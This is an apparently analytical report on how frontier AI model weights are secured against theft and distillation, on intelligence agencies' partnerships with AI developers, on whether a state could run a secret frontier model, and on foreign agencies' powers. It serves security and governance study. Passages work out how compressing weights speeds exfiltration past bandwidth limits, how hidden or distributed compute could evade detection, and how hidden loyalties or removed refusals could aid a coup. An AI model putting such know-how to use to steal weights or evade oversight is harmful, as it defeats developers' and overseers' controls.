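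Another defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary. A company can reduce the need for direct access by letting researchers use the model through software that answers their requests but does not let them copy the weights. It can also require two people to approve any operation on the weights themselves.

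Vetting is meant to catch people who would abuse their access. The SL5 draft has five vetting tiers. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough, since a company can interview an applicant's references but can't search secret files for links to a foreign intelligence service.

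Hardware also needs checking, because an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every other defence. Under the draft, companies would test samples of their AI chips and inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical measurements. The draft also requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on cables between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

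The simplest defence is to limit how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could copy them in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying them would take about 185 days. The developer would have half a year to notice, and by then would probably have a better model. The limit should be built into the hardware, so that a hacker who controls the software can't raise it. Anthropic's more than 100 security controls include preliminary limits on outgoing data.

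Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would make a 2-terabyte file of weights take about 185 days to steal, but a thief can shrink the file first by storing each number less precisely. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would lower the model's quality somewhat and reduce the time to about 46 days. The limit also applies to the model's legitimate answers. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research team. A million people reading answers at once might need 200 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could steal the full 2 terabytes in less than a day. Splitting the customers between several sites gives limited protection, since a thief could take a different part of the file from each.

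This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the method. The method works best for models that developers use only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect these to become the most valuable models as companies use AI to automate their research.

### What an agency can add

Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 required the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center by 3 October 2026. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint red-team exercises (practice attacks), do security research that companies can't do alone, and help protect data centres. They may also give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

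Intelligence on attackers is probably the most valuable of these. The NSA might intercept a foreign service discussing which employee to recruit or which supplier to compromise, and a company has no lawful way to get that information. The agency's red teams also know techniques that private testers may never have seen. RAND's requirements for SL4 include testers with experience of intelligence agencies.

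Some equipment is available only through the government. Thiergart and colleagues mention NSA-certified encryption devices that meet a higher standard than those on general sale, and the Trusted Foundry programme for making chips securely. Companies normally need a government contract to use either.

Government vetting fits AI companies less well. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that companies depend heavily on foreign technical staff they can't replace. A faster check designed for AI workers might help, but it would have to accept people who couldn't get an ordinary clearance.

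Little is public about what the partnerships have done. The NSA's statement of 8 December, which Lotz quoted, did not describe the help.

### Distillation is a different problem

The agencies' most visible help so far has concerned distillation, training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, they extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reported that they allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts and platforms.

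OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the White House had done so in an April memo. China's embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' evidence, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation.

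Distillation is also a normal research method that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory calls the method legitimate and useful. The complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief an exact copy, while distilling the model produces an imitation with some of its abilities. The company doing the distilling also needs its own starting model, chips and engineers, but it can sign up as a customer instead of breaking in.

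Defences against theft do little against distillation. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of a 2-terabyte model, and the developer sends them out deliberately. A limit on outgoing data would stop this only if it were strict enough to stop ordinary business too. Confidential computing and staff vetting don't help either.

A developer can instead check who its customers are, look for accounts that act together, and reveal less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic shows customers summaries of that reasoning, and on Fable 5 it also has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text the main model writes between steps of a task. To test these measures, the company trained other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less coding and hacking ability than they otherwise would have, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls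 the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Agencies can help by comparing evidence from several companies and tracing accounts to whoever is behind them. The April memo promised to share information and help companies coordinate, but a commentary in Lawfare called the planned measures underwhelming. Anthropic's risk report warns, however, that closing off legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

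### The agencies' own losses

In 2013 Edward Snowden used his administrator access to copy a huge number of NSA documents. The agency then said it would require two people for certain administrator tasks, a precaution that frontier developers now use for their weights.

The CIA lost more data. It learned of the theft, which took place in 2016, only when WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of files on the agency's hacking tools, in March 2017. A CIA task force estimated that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which is the size of 17 copies of the 2-terabyte model. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

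The NSA also lost the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published. In November 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and ODNI. That breach is weaker evidence of how well the agencies guard their most sensitive files, which they keep on separate networks.

This record may make intelligence agencies look worse at protecting secrets than they are, because they face the strongest attackers in the world and outsiders hear about their failures but not about the attacks they stop. The CIA did keep its ownership of Crypto AG largely secret for decades. Still, the failures show that material is not necessarily safe once an agency has it.

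Snowden and Schulte both had Top Secret clearances, so AI companies shouldn't rely on government vetting alone. Two-person approval and limits on copying might have stopped either man, and a company can adopt both without handing control to an agency. The losses are also a reason to keep few copies of the weights. If the NSA runs a model on its own computers or receives a copy for testing, thieves have one more copy to target.

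### Can a company trust its protector?

An agency that tests a company's defences learns where the weights are and how to reach them. Section 4(c) has no rule on what the agency may do with that knowledge. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services use state power to operate domestically. A company also can't easily check a classified device that the NSA recommends, and the NSA previously recommended the Dual EC random number generator, which is widely suspected of containing a backdoor.

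The NSA is probably not the main threat to an American developer's model weights, because secretly stealing them would be legally risky and the agency can usually buy access or receive a model for testing. It has a stronger motive to steal when a company refuses the government's terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Such a company might hesitate to let the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, inspect its network.

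Companies can lower the risk by accepting warnings and written findings without giving an agency standing access, keeping the encryption keys themselves, and hiring private red teams as well. They can also pair an NSA-certified encryption device with one from an unrelated supplier. Thiergart and colleagues take this idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two", and it works whether China or the NSA is behind the hidden weakness. None of this would stop an agency that recruited an employee, so a company has to watch for American recruiters as well as foreign ones.

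Secrecy also slows research. Thiergart says that splitting knowledge into compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights, which is how many work today. Help from agencies might also come with pressure to exclude foreigners, like the Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's models.

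Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights but withholds its caveats about six of them, without identifying the six. This may be sensible, since the caveats would show a thief where to start. But it prevents outsiders from judging whether the controls are good enough, and a classified NSA assessment would have the same problem. Public standards such as the SL5 draft avoid part of this problem, because anyone can read and criticise them while each company keeps the details of its own system secret. The strictest measures make sense only for the few models whose theft would do serious harm, so most researchers could keep working as they do now.

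## Could a state hold frontier AI capability in secret?

Secret state capability means AI capability that a government has without the knowledge of the public, most legislators or rival states. A government that can protect a model from theft can also hide one from its rivals and its own citizens. No public evidence shows that any state has a secret model ahead of the companies' best, but a well-kept secret would leave none. Cryptography is a better case to study first, because the people who held secret leads there later admitted it and gave dates.

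### Secret leads in cryptography

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued in a secret paper that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* traces Ellis's inspiration to an earlier American idea, in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. Ellis's scheme was impractical. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical one that was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a method very similar to the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

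Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977, about four years after Cocks's discovery, according to The Aperiodical. GCHQ kept quiet for another 20 years. In December 1997 it began publishing six papers from 1970 to 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel. The secret therefore lasted about 27 years, but GCHQ's lead lasted only four to six. GCHQ also did little with the discovery. At the end of 1977, after the academics had published, Ellis wrote that people were only then considering applications.

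Differential cryptanalysis gave a longer lead. IBM's team knew the attack well by 1974, 16 years before open researchers published it. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist the attack, then kept quiet about it. Coppersmith explained that publishing even the design rules would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage over other countries. Outsiders worked out several of the rules by studying the finished cipher, but they didn't discover the attack for years.

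A mathematical discovery is easy to keep secret because it may need only one or two people and no equipment. Cocks later recalled that his had taken about half an hour. An agency can also use a new attack on intercepted messages without the sender noticing. The main risk to the secret is that someone else will have the same idea.

Some AI secrets are ideas, such as a better way to train models, that may fit on a few pages. An agency could keep such an idea secret for years if nobody else thought of it, but more people are now working on the same problems. Three companies made progress towards the encryption findings of 2026, and the secret lasted only a few months. A trained frontier model is even harder to hide, because making one requires an industrial-scale facility.

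### Four forms of secret AI capability

A government could get a secret model by making one, modifying one, borrowing one or stealing one.

| Form | What it needs | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model from nothing | Tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, a huge power supply, leading researchers | Buildings, power use, chip orders, researchers who disappear from public work |
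| Adapting a commercial or open model on classified data | A copy of the weights, perhaps a few thousand chips, a small team | Contracts, staff at the developer or cloud company |
| Early or exclusive use of a company's unreleased model | The company's agreement | The company's staff, rivals who make the same progress |
| Running stolen weights | A successful theft, at least one rack of chips | The developer's security team, foreign spies, use of the model in attacks |

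### What a secret training run would take

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations. A chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second does 8.64 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 days, so finishing a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in that time takes about 116,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 160 megawatts.

The run is larger on current figures. Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a frontier model of 2026, probably Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. Nvidia's GB200 chip can do 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision common in training, according to SemiAnalysis. Lambda, a cloud company, says large training runs typically achieve 35 to 45 percent of a chip's maximum. At 40 percent, each chip again does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. Nvidia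 puts 72 of these chips in a rack, which Nesov says draws 140 kilowatts, or about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent.

| Run | Chips | Power for the racks | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days | 150,000 | 290 MW | 350 to 440 MW |
| The same run spread over a year | 41,000 | 80 MW | 96 to 120 MW |
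| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days | 58,000 | 113 MW | 135 to 170 MW |

The last row is a training run the size of Grok 4's, which a mid-2026 summary from Epoch AI lists as the largest known. All these numbers are rough. Training at lower precision could cut the number of chips needed by up to about half, but developers also need a lot of computing power for experiments before the final run.

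AI companies could fit the 100-day training run into part of one site. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946. The government sites whose size is public are far smaller. The NSA's data centre in Utah was a 65-megawatt site when it was built, according to press reports, and El Capitan, the US supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts. The run would need at least five times as much power as the Utah site.

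In May, a chip shortage kept the newest versions of ChatGPT off American agencies' classified networks, which is the best evidence that they have no secret cluster of this size. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites officials who said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to fix the shortage. They said Congress still had to fund the request, and that the White House was moving $800 million from elsewhere to get some capacity sooner. If the agencies lacked the chips to run the best commercial model, they were presumably not training a better one. An even more secret programme might exist that these officials had not heard of, but it would have been competing for the same scarce chips.

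A secret project would also have to keep up with the growth of frontier training runs. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI (2026). If that continues, a government that starts building for today's frontier will open its site when the largest runs use about 25 times as much computing. Spreading a run over a year to draw less power would also leave the model out of date when it is finished.

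### Starting from somebody else's model

Adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. An agency that further trained a model on classified data, using 1 percent of the computing that went into the original, would need about 1,500 chips for 100 days. These would fill 21 racks, draw 3 megawatts and fit easily into an ordinary data centre. If the model is open-weight, the agency can download it without the developer knowing.

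When a state uses a closed AI model, several companies know about it. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon, which ran the software platform and the cloud. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to put xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and six other companies' models on classified systems. Suppliers also publicize this work. Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the two companies announced an AI cloud for American spies in secure data centres a month later.

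The public can therefore learn roughly which models the agencies have, but not how good those models become after training on the agencies' own files. The NSA has decades of intercepted foreign speech and a large collection of hacking techniques. A model trained on them might be far better than the public version at understanding a rare dialect or breaking into a particular kind of router, and no public test would show it. This is probably the most common form of secret capability, or soon will be, though it makes a model better at a few tasks rather than smarter in general.

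Exclusive use of an unreleased model could give a government a broader but probably shorter lead, because the company wants to sell the model and its competitors are usually not far behind. Such arrangements have also leaked so far. Officials described the terms of a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA to the New York Times before the two sides had finished it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the loss within two weeks of the government order that caused it.

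Companies may become more secretive. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. A company might then use its best models mainly for its own research and have less reason to sell them. Its government might press for secrecy, and the company would fear theft more, since a thief could catch up quickly. The company might also hide its progress from its own government to avoid a takeover. In each case, the gap between the best existing model and the best one on sale would grow, and an agency with access to the best model would secretly have a capability that others couldn't buy.

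Running stolen weights takes little equipment. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one rack can hold the model with memory to spare for running it. That rack draws 140 kilowatts, no more than a mid-sized commercial building might. Running thousands of copies at once would take many more racks.

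### How outsiders could find a hidden site

Large AI sites are visible from space mainly because of their cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Distance and a closed political system don't hide them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The limits of detection matter to people who want AI treaties, because a treaty is of little use if a party can secretly break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a site must be before each detection method fails. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. A site a tenth that size has coolers that look like those on a hospital or supermarket,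 and one a hundredth the size fits in a 12-metre container. An automated search of satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

Power records are of limited help. A steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to any of several hundred data centres, or to a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and a government hiding a project at home also controls the records. Sales records are more useful because so few companies make advanced chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The 150,000 chips in the example could be among that million, so sales records alone cannot rule out a secret run.

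All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 100-day run needs about 375,000 H100-equivalents and is probably too big to hide. The year-long version needs about 100,000, the top of that range. A government might build underground, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that states already have ways of sensing underground construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that well-guarded underwater sites would be hard to find.

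Another option is to spread the work over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who uses ordinary internet connections and keeps every site to 16 H100-equivalents. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needed about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. Training was so inefficient that the model was only as good as one trained at a single site with about a fifth of the computing. The frontier run is 13 times larger, so this method is infeasible for it. But a state hiding from rivals could use bigger sites and its own cables, which would be expensive but probably feasible. About 40 sites of just under 10 megawatts each would supply enough power for the 100-day run, and Rahman found that larger sites reduce the extra cost considerably.

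A state may be able to hide its use of a data centre more easily than the building itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's admission that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it. A government could rent a third of a well-known commercial site for a few months, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. The owner's staff would know they had a large new customer, though perhaps not what it was training.

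People are the most likely source of a leak. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of specialists, and most of them work for a few companies that notice when a rival's staff leave. A halt in publication can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the American public and nearly all of Congress until 1945, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it. If a state ran a secret AI project, its main rival might likewise learn of it before its own citizens did.

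Public research also understates what a rival can detect. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch, and they intercept messages and recruit informants.

### What NSPM-11 provides for

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 provides for several things that a secret programme would need. Section 4(b) ordered officials to write a computing plan within 90 days, by 3 September. The plan should include new high-security AI computing facilities, able to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and an AI testing range. Section 2(b) lets agencies develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The classified annex was also due by 3 September.

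The White House text doesn't specify whether the new facilities are for training models or only for running them. The rest of the memorandum suggests they are only for running them. Section 2(b) requires agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI ("shall") but only permits them to develop their own ("may"), and most of the document concerns buying from companies. Nguyen and Horowitz read it the same way. In his half of their article, Nguyen describes a government "unable to outbuild the frontier" that tries to manage its suppliers instead. As a former NSA official, he could not reveal a secret programme, but he also did not have to describe the government this way.

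A gigawatt of AI computing costs something like $40 billion, so the $9 billion that the White House approved could still buy roughly 200 megawatts. If the agencies put it all in one place, that would cover most of the power the racks need in the example's 100-day run. They will more likely divide the capacity among separate networks and use it for everyday work. But a cluster built for running models can usually train them too, so Congress should ask how the agencies plan to use any large site.

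Parts of the memorandum work against secrecy within the government. It orders shared pools of data and models, and calls for agencies to make any AI they develop available to one another where possible. Sharing a model among a dozen agencies makes it more valuable, but it also means many more people know about it.

### Could secret AI help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to make the attempt fail. AI that could do their work would make their cooperation unnecessary. A president might fill the armed forces with systems that obey him personally. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model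 that the government then adopts. Or a small group with sole access to AI much stronger than anyone else's might use it to plan, hack, design weapons and influence the public.

Signals intelligence agencies could abuse exclusive access to frontier AI because they already hold private messages and hacking tools, and they work behind legal secrecy. AI would reduce the number of people needed to carry out an abuse, and so the number who could object or talk to a senator. Under SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed 150,000 telegrams each month. At the price Nesov gives, $10 per million tokens, Mythos 5 could read that many for about $300 if each came to 200 tokens. Secrecy adds to the danger because judges, journalists and opposition politicians cannot defend themselves against a tool they don't know exists.

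One objection is that an American agency could not keep such a tool to itself, because it runs companies' models on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. Plotters would have to deceive or recruit people in several companies and in the agency, and the leaks of 2026 suggest that someone would reveal the secret.

This reply is good for now, but it applies more to getting a model than to using one. Anthropic could not see what the Defense Department typed into Claude Gov. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 also aims to leave suppliers without an off switch, so a company that discovered a plot might be unable to stop it. The reply also assumes that the company's leaders are not among the plotters, but Davidson and colleagues worry about them too.

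A takeover by a small group in an agency is unlikely for now, because several developers have models of similar strength and a coup still needs people willing to use force. The risk would grow if one project, public or secret, moved far ahead of the rest. Davidson and colleagues therefore want more than one group to have access to the strongest AI, and want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. That refusal would not block any lawful use by an agency. But an agency that adapts a model on its own computers could train the refusal out without the developer seeing it.

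## How do agencies outside the United States deal with AI developers?

The NSA can summon the heads of the leading AI developers because most of them run American companies. Agencies in other countries, except China, depend on foreign-owned models and have fewer ways to press for access.

| | Legal power over companies | Access to frontier models | Who tests | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
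| **Britain** | Secret notices and warrants, which can reach foreign firms | By developers' goodwill, which Washington can interrupt | A civilian institute with ties to GCHQ | Some test results, but very little about notices |
| **Israel** | Strong over local telephone companies, contractual over American cloud firms | Commercial purchase, plus the army's own models | Apparently the army itself | Mostly what journalists uncover |
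| **China** | A broad duty to help intelligence work | Chinese developers' models | The internet regulator | The rules and some purchasing notices |
| **Australia and Canada** | Orders to assist in Australia, narrower powers in Canada | Mostly American services | Young national institutes | Joint guidance and the value of some contracts |

### Britain: what the state can demand

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British agencies intercept messages, hack into devices and collect some data in bulk. A minister normally issues warrants for these powers, and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve them. The Act defines a communication to include signals between "a person and a thing", so it covers a chatbot conversation more clearly than the older American definitions do.

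Because a warrant is useless if the company can't read the data, a minister can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to carry out warrants. The notice can require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied, and it can cover foreign companies and what they do abroad. A Judicial Commissioner has to approve the notice. According to the copy of the Act held by GUARDINT, a commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, but the minister can then ask the head of the commissioners to decide instead. Companies that receive a notice are not allowed to reveal it.

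The Act also has a vaguer power, the national security notice, which lets the minister order a company to take whatever steps the minister thinks are necessary for national security. The minister can't use it mainly to avoid needing a warrant. Section 252 (*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*) makes whatever the notice requires "lawful for all purposes". Neither kind of notice seems designed for obtaining model weights. A minister might try to use a national security notice to make a developer change a model, but no public case has tested this.

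### The order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt them when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, and Apple cannot read most of their data. In January 2025 the UK Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice requiring the company to keep its access. A later court filing indicated that the order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

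Apple didn't build a way in. That February it withdrew the feature from new British users and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the first hearing secret. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step" in Singh and Johnson (2025), *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The ruling also records President Trump saying he had told the British "you can't do this". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand.

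Britain dropped only part of its demand on Apple. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing the government. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a new one in 2026.

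On 19 November 2026 the tribunal stated for the first time that the British government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorised briefings to The Times and the Financial Times about the notice, so confirming it would tell an enemy little new. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

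A government spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a house, and said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. This is a fair description of ordinary iCloud accounts, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to regain keys it deliberately gave up. Hackers can also attack any access kept for police. In 2024, American officials found that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

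The order has so far produced a stalemate. New British users can't get Apple's stronger protection, but as of 21 November those who already had it could still use it, because Apple had set no deadline for turning it off. Users elsewhere are unaffected. The British government could change what Apple sold in Britain, but it backed away from a worldwide demand when Washington objected.

The most important question for AI companies in the 2027 hearing is whether the Act lets ministers control the security features a company offers. If it does, a minister could secretly stop a developer from selling customers in Britain a chatbot whose conversations even the developer can't read. This wouldn't affect most chatbots, because their developers can read the conversations.

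### GCHQ and the AI Security Institute

Britain chose a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a leading role. The institute has no power to make a developer hand over a model. Its researchers also don't learn how companies train their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

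The institute is still close to GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, its interim director for part of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain government agencies and companies. In April, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the institute. This could mean that GCHQ's staff ran the model themselves, or that the institute ran it for them. Both GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, and its hackers would have obvious uses for the model. No published agreement rules out its use for hacking, so a developer that lends Britain a model for safety testing may also be lending it to a spy agency.

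GCHQ published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in 2018. The procedure starts from a preference for disclosure, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the oversight committee. This gives defenders a stronger formal position than they have in the American process, but GCHQ still runs both cyber defence and intelligence collection.

The civilian institute has probably made more information public than GCHQ would have. In April it published an assessment of Mythos, which PoliticsHome described as the only independent one in the world. The British government was also the only one besides the American government known to have direct access to Mythos. Two pilot projects using frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in British government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against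 growing AI risks* (2026).

### Seventeen days without access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had not let the institute test one of its models before release. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before, so the change did not yet affect every developer.

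The reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That may be true if American testers had finished first in earlier cases, but British officials evidently had not expected it.

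The White House relented by 11 October. The Telegraph first reported the reversal, and the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government said the institute was testing the latest models after working with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico story, but the gap for Mythos 5.1 was closer to six weeks.

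Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the Telegraph's report that lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, led to the reversal. In that account, the restored access included models from Google DeepMind. If the ban did cover DeepMind, the company's American ownership mattered more than its London headquarters.

Britain had no legal response to the request. The Investigatory Powers Act let ministers force a company to preserve access to a suspect's backups, but gave them no obvious way to demand an unreleased model for testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling AI in Britain. But a developer might withdraw its product, as Apple did, which would hurt British users and still leave the institute without the model.

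### Israel: a supplier that withdrew

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The model's existence is fairly well established, because a former military intelligence technologist had described the project at a public conference in 2024. He said the team needed to collect as much Arabic text as possible. The reporters put the collection at about 100 billion words.

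Commercial models were weaker in the spoken dialects that Palestinians use, which gave the unit a good reason to train its own. The model was meant to answer questions about people under surveillance and find patterns in their conversations. According to the reporters' sources, engineers who normally worked for American technology companies helped during reserve duty. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it. The army did not answer their detailed questions about the model.

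An agency working without a frontier developer can't match the best general model, but it has data that no company can buy. The people whose private calls became training data had no way to object, and few could have known about it.

In August 2025, a second investigation by the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022, mostly in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said it used the recordings to choose bombing targets in Gaza, among other things. Microsoft had announced in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its products to harm people in Gaza, but it hired a law firm for a new review after the August story.

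On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's review had found support for parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. The company relied on its own business records for the review because its privacy commitments kept it from looking at the customer's files. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August story, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon.

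A supplier can therefore refuse service, as Microsoft did to one unit of the Israeli military while keeping its other business with the military. But Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what the unit was doing, and by then the unit had moved the data. The refusal raised the unit's costs without ending the surveillance. It would have had even less effect if the army had been running a model on its own computers.

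Israel had already protected itself against refusal in a separate contract, a $1.2 billion cloud deal called Project Nimbus that it made with Google and Amazon in 2021. In October 2025 the Guardian, citing leaked documents, reported that the contract forbids the companies to suspend Israel's service, even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms. If a foreign court made them hand over Israeli data under a gag order, the companies reportedly also had to alert Israel secretly by paying it a sum that matched the foreign country's telephone code. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal duties. The ban on suspension resembles the control that NSPM-11 seeks for American agencies, and Israel obtained it five years earlier as an ordinary customer.

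### China: a duty to help, and a rule on flaws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies request that help. Western officials often cite the two articles as proof that any Chinese company must spy on demand.

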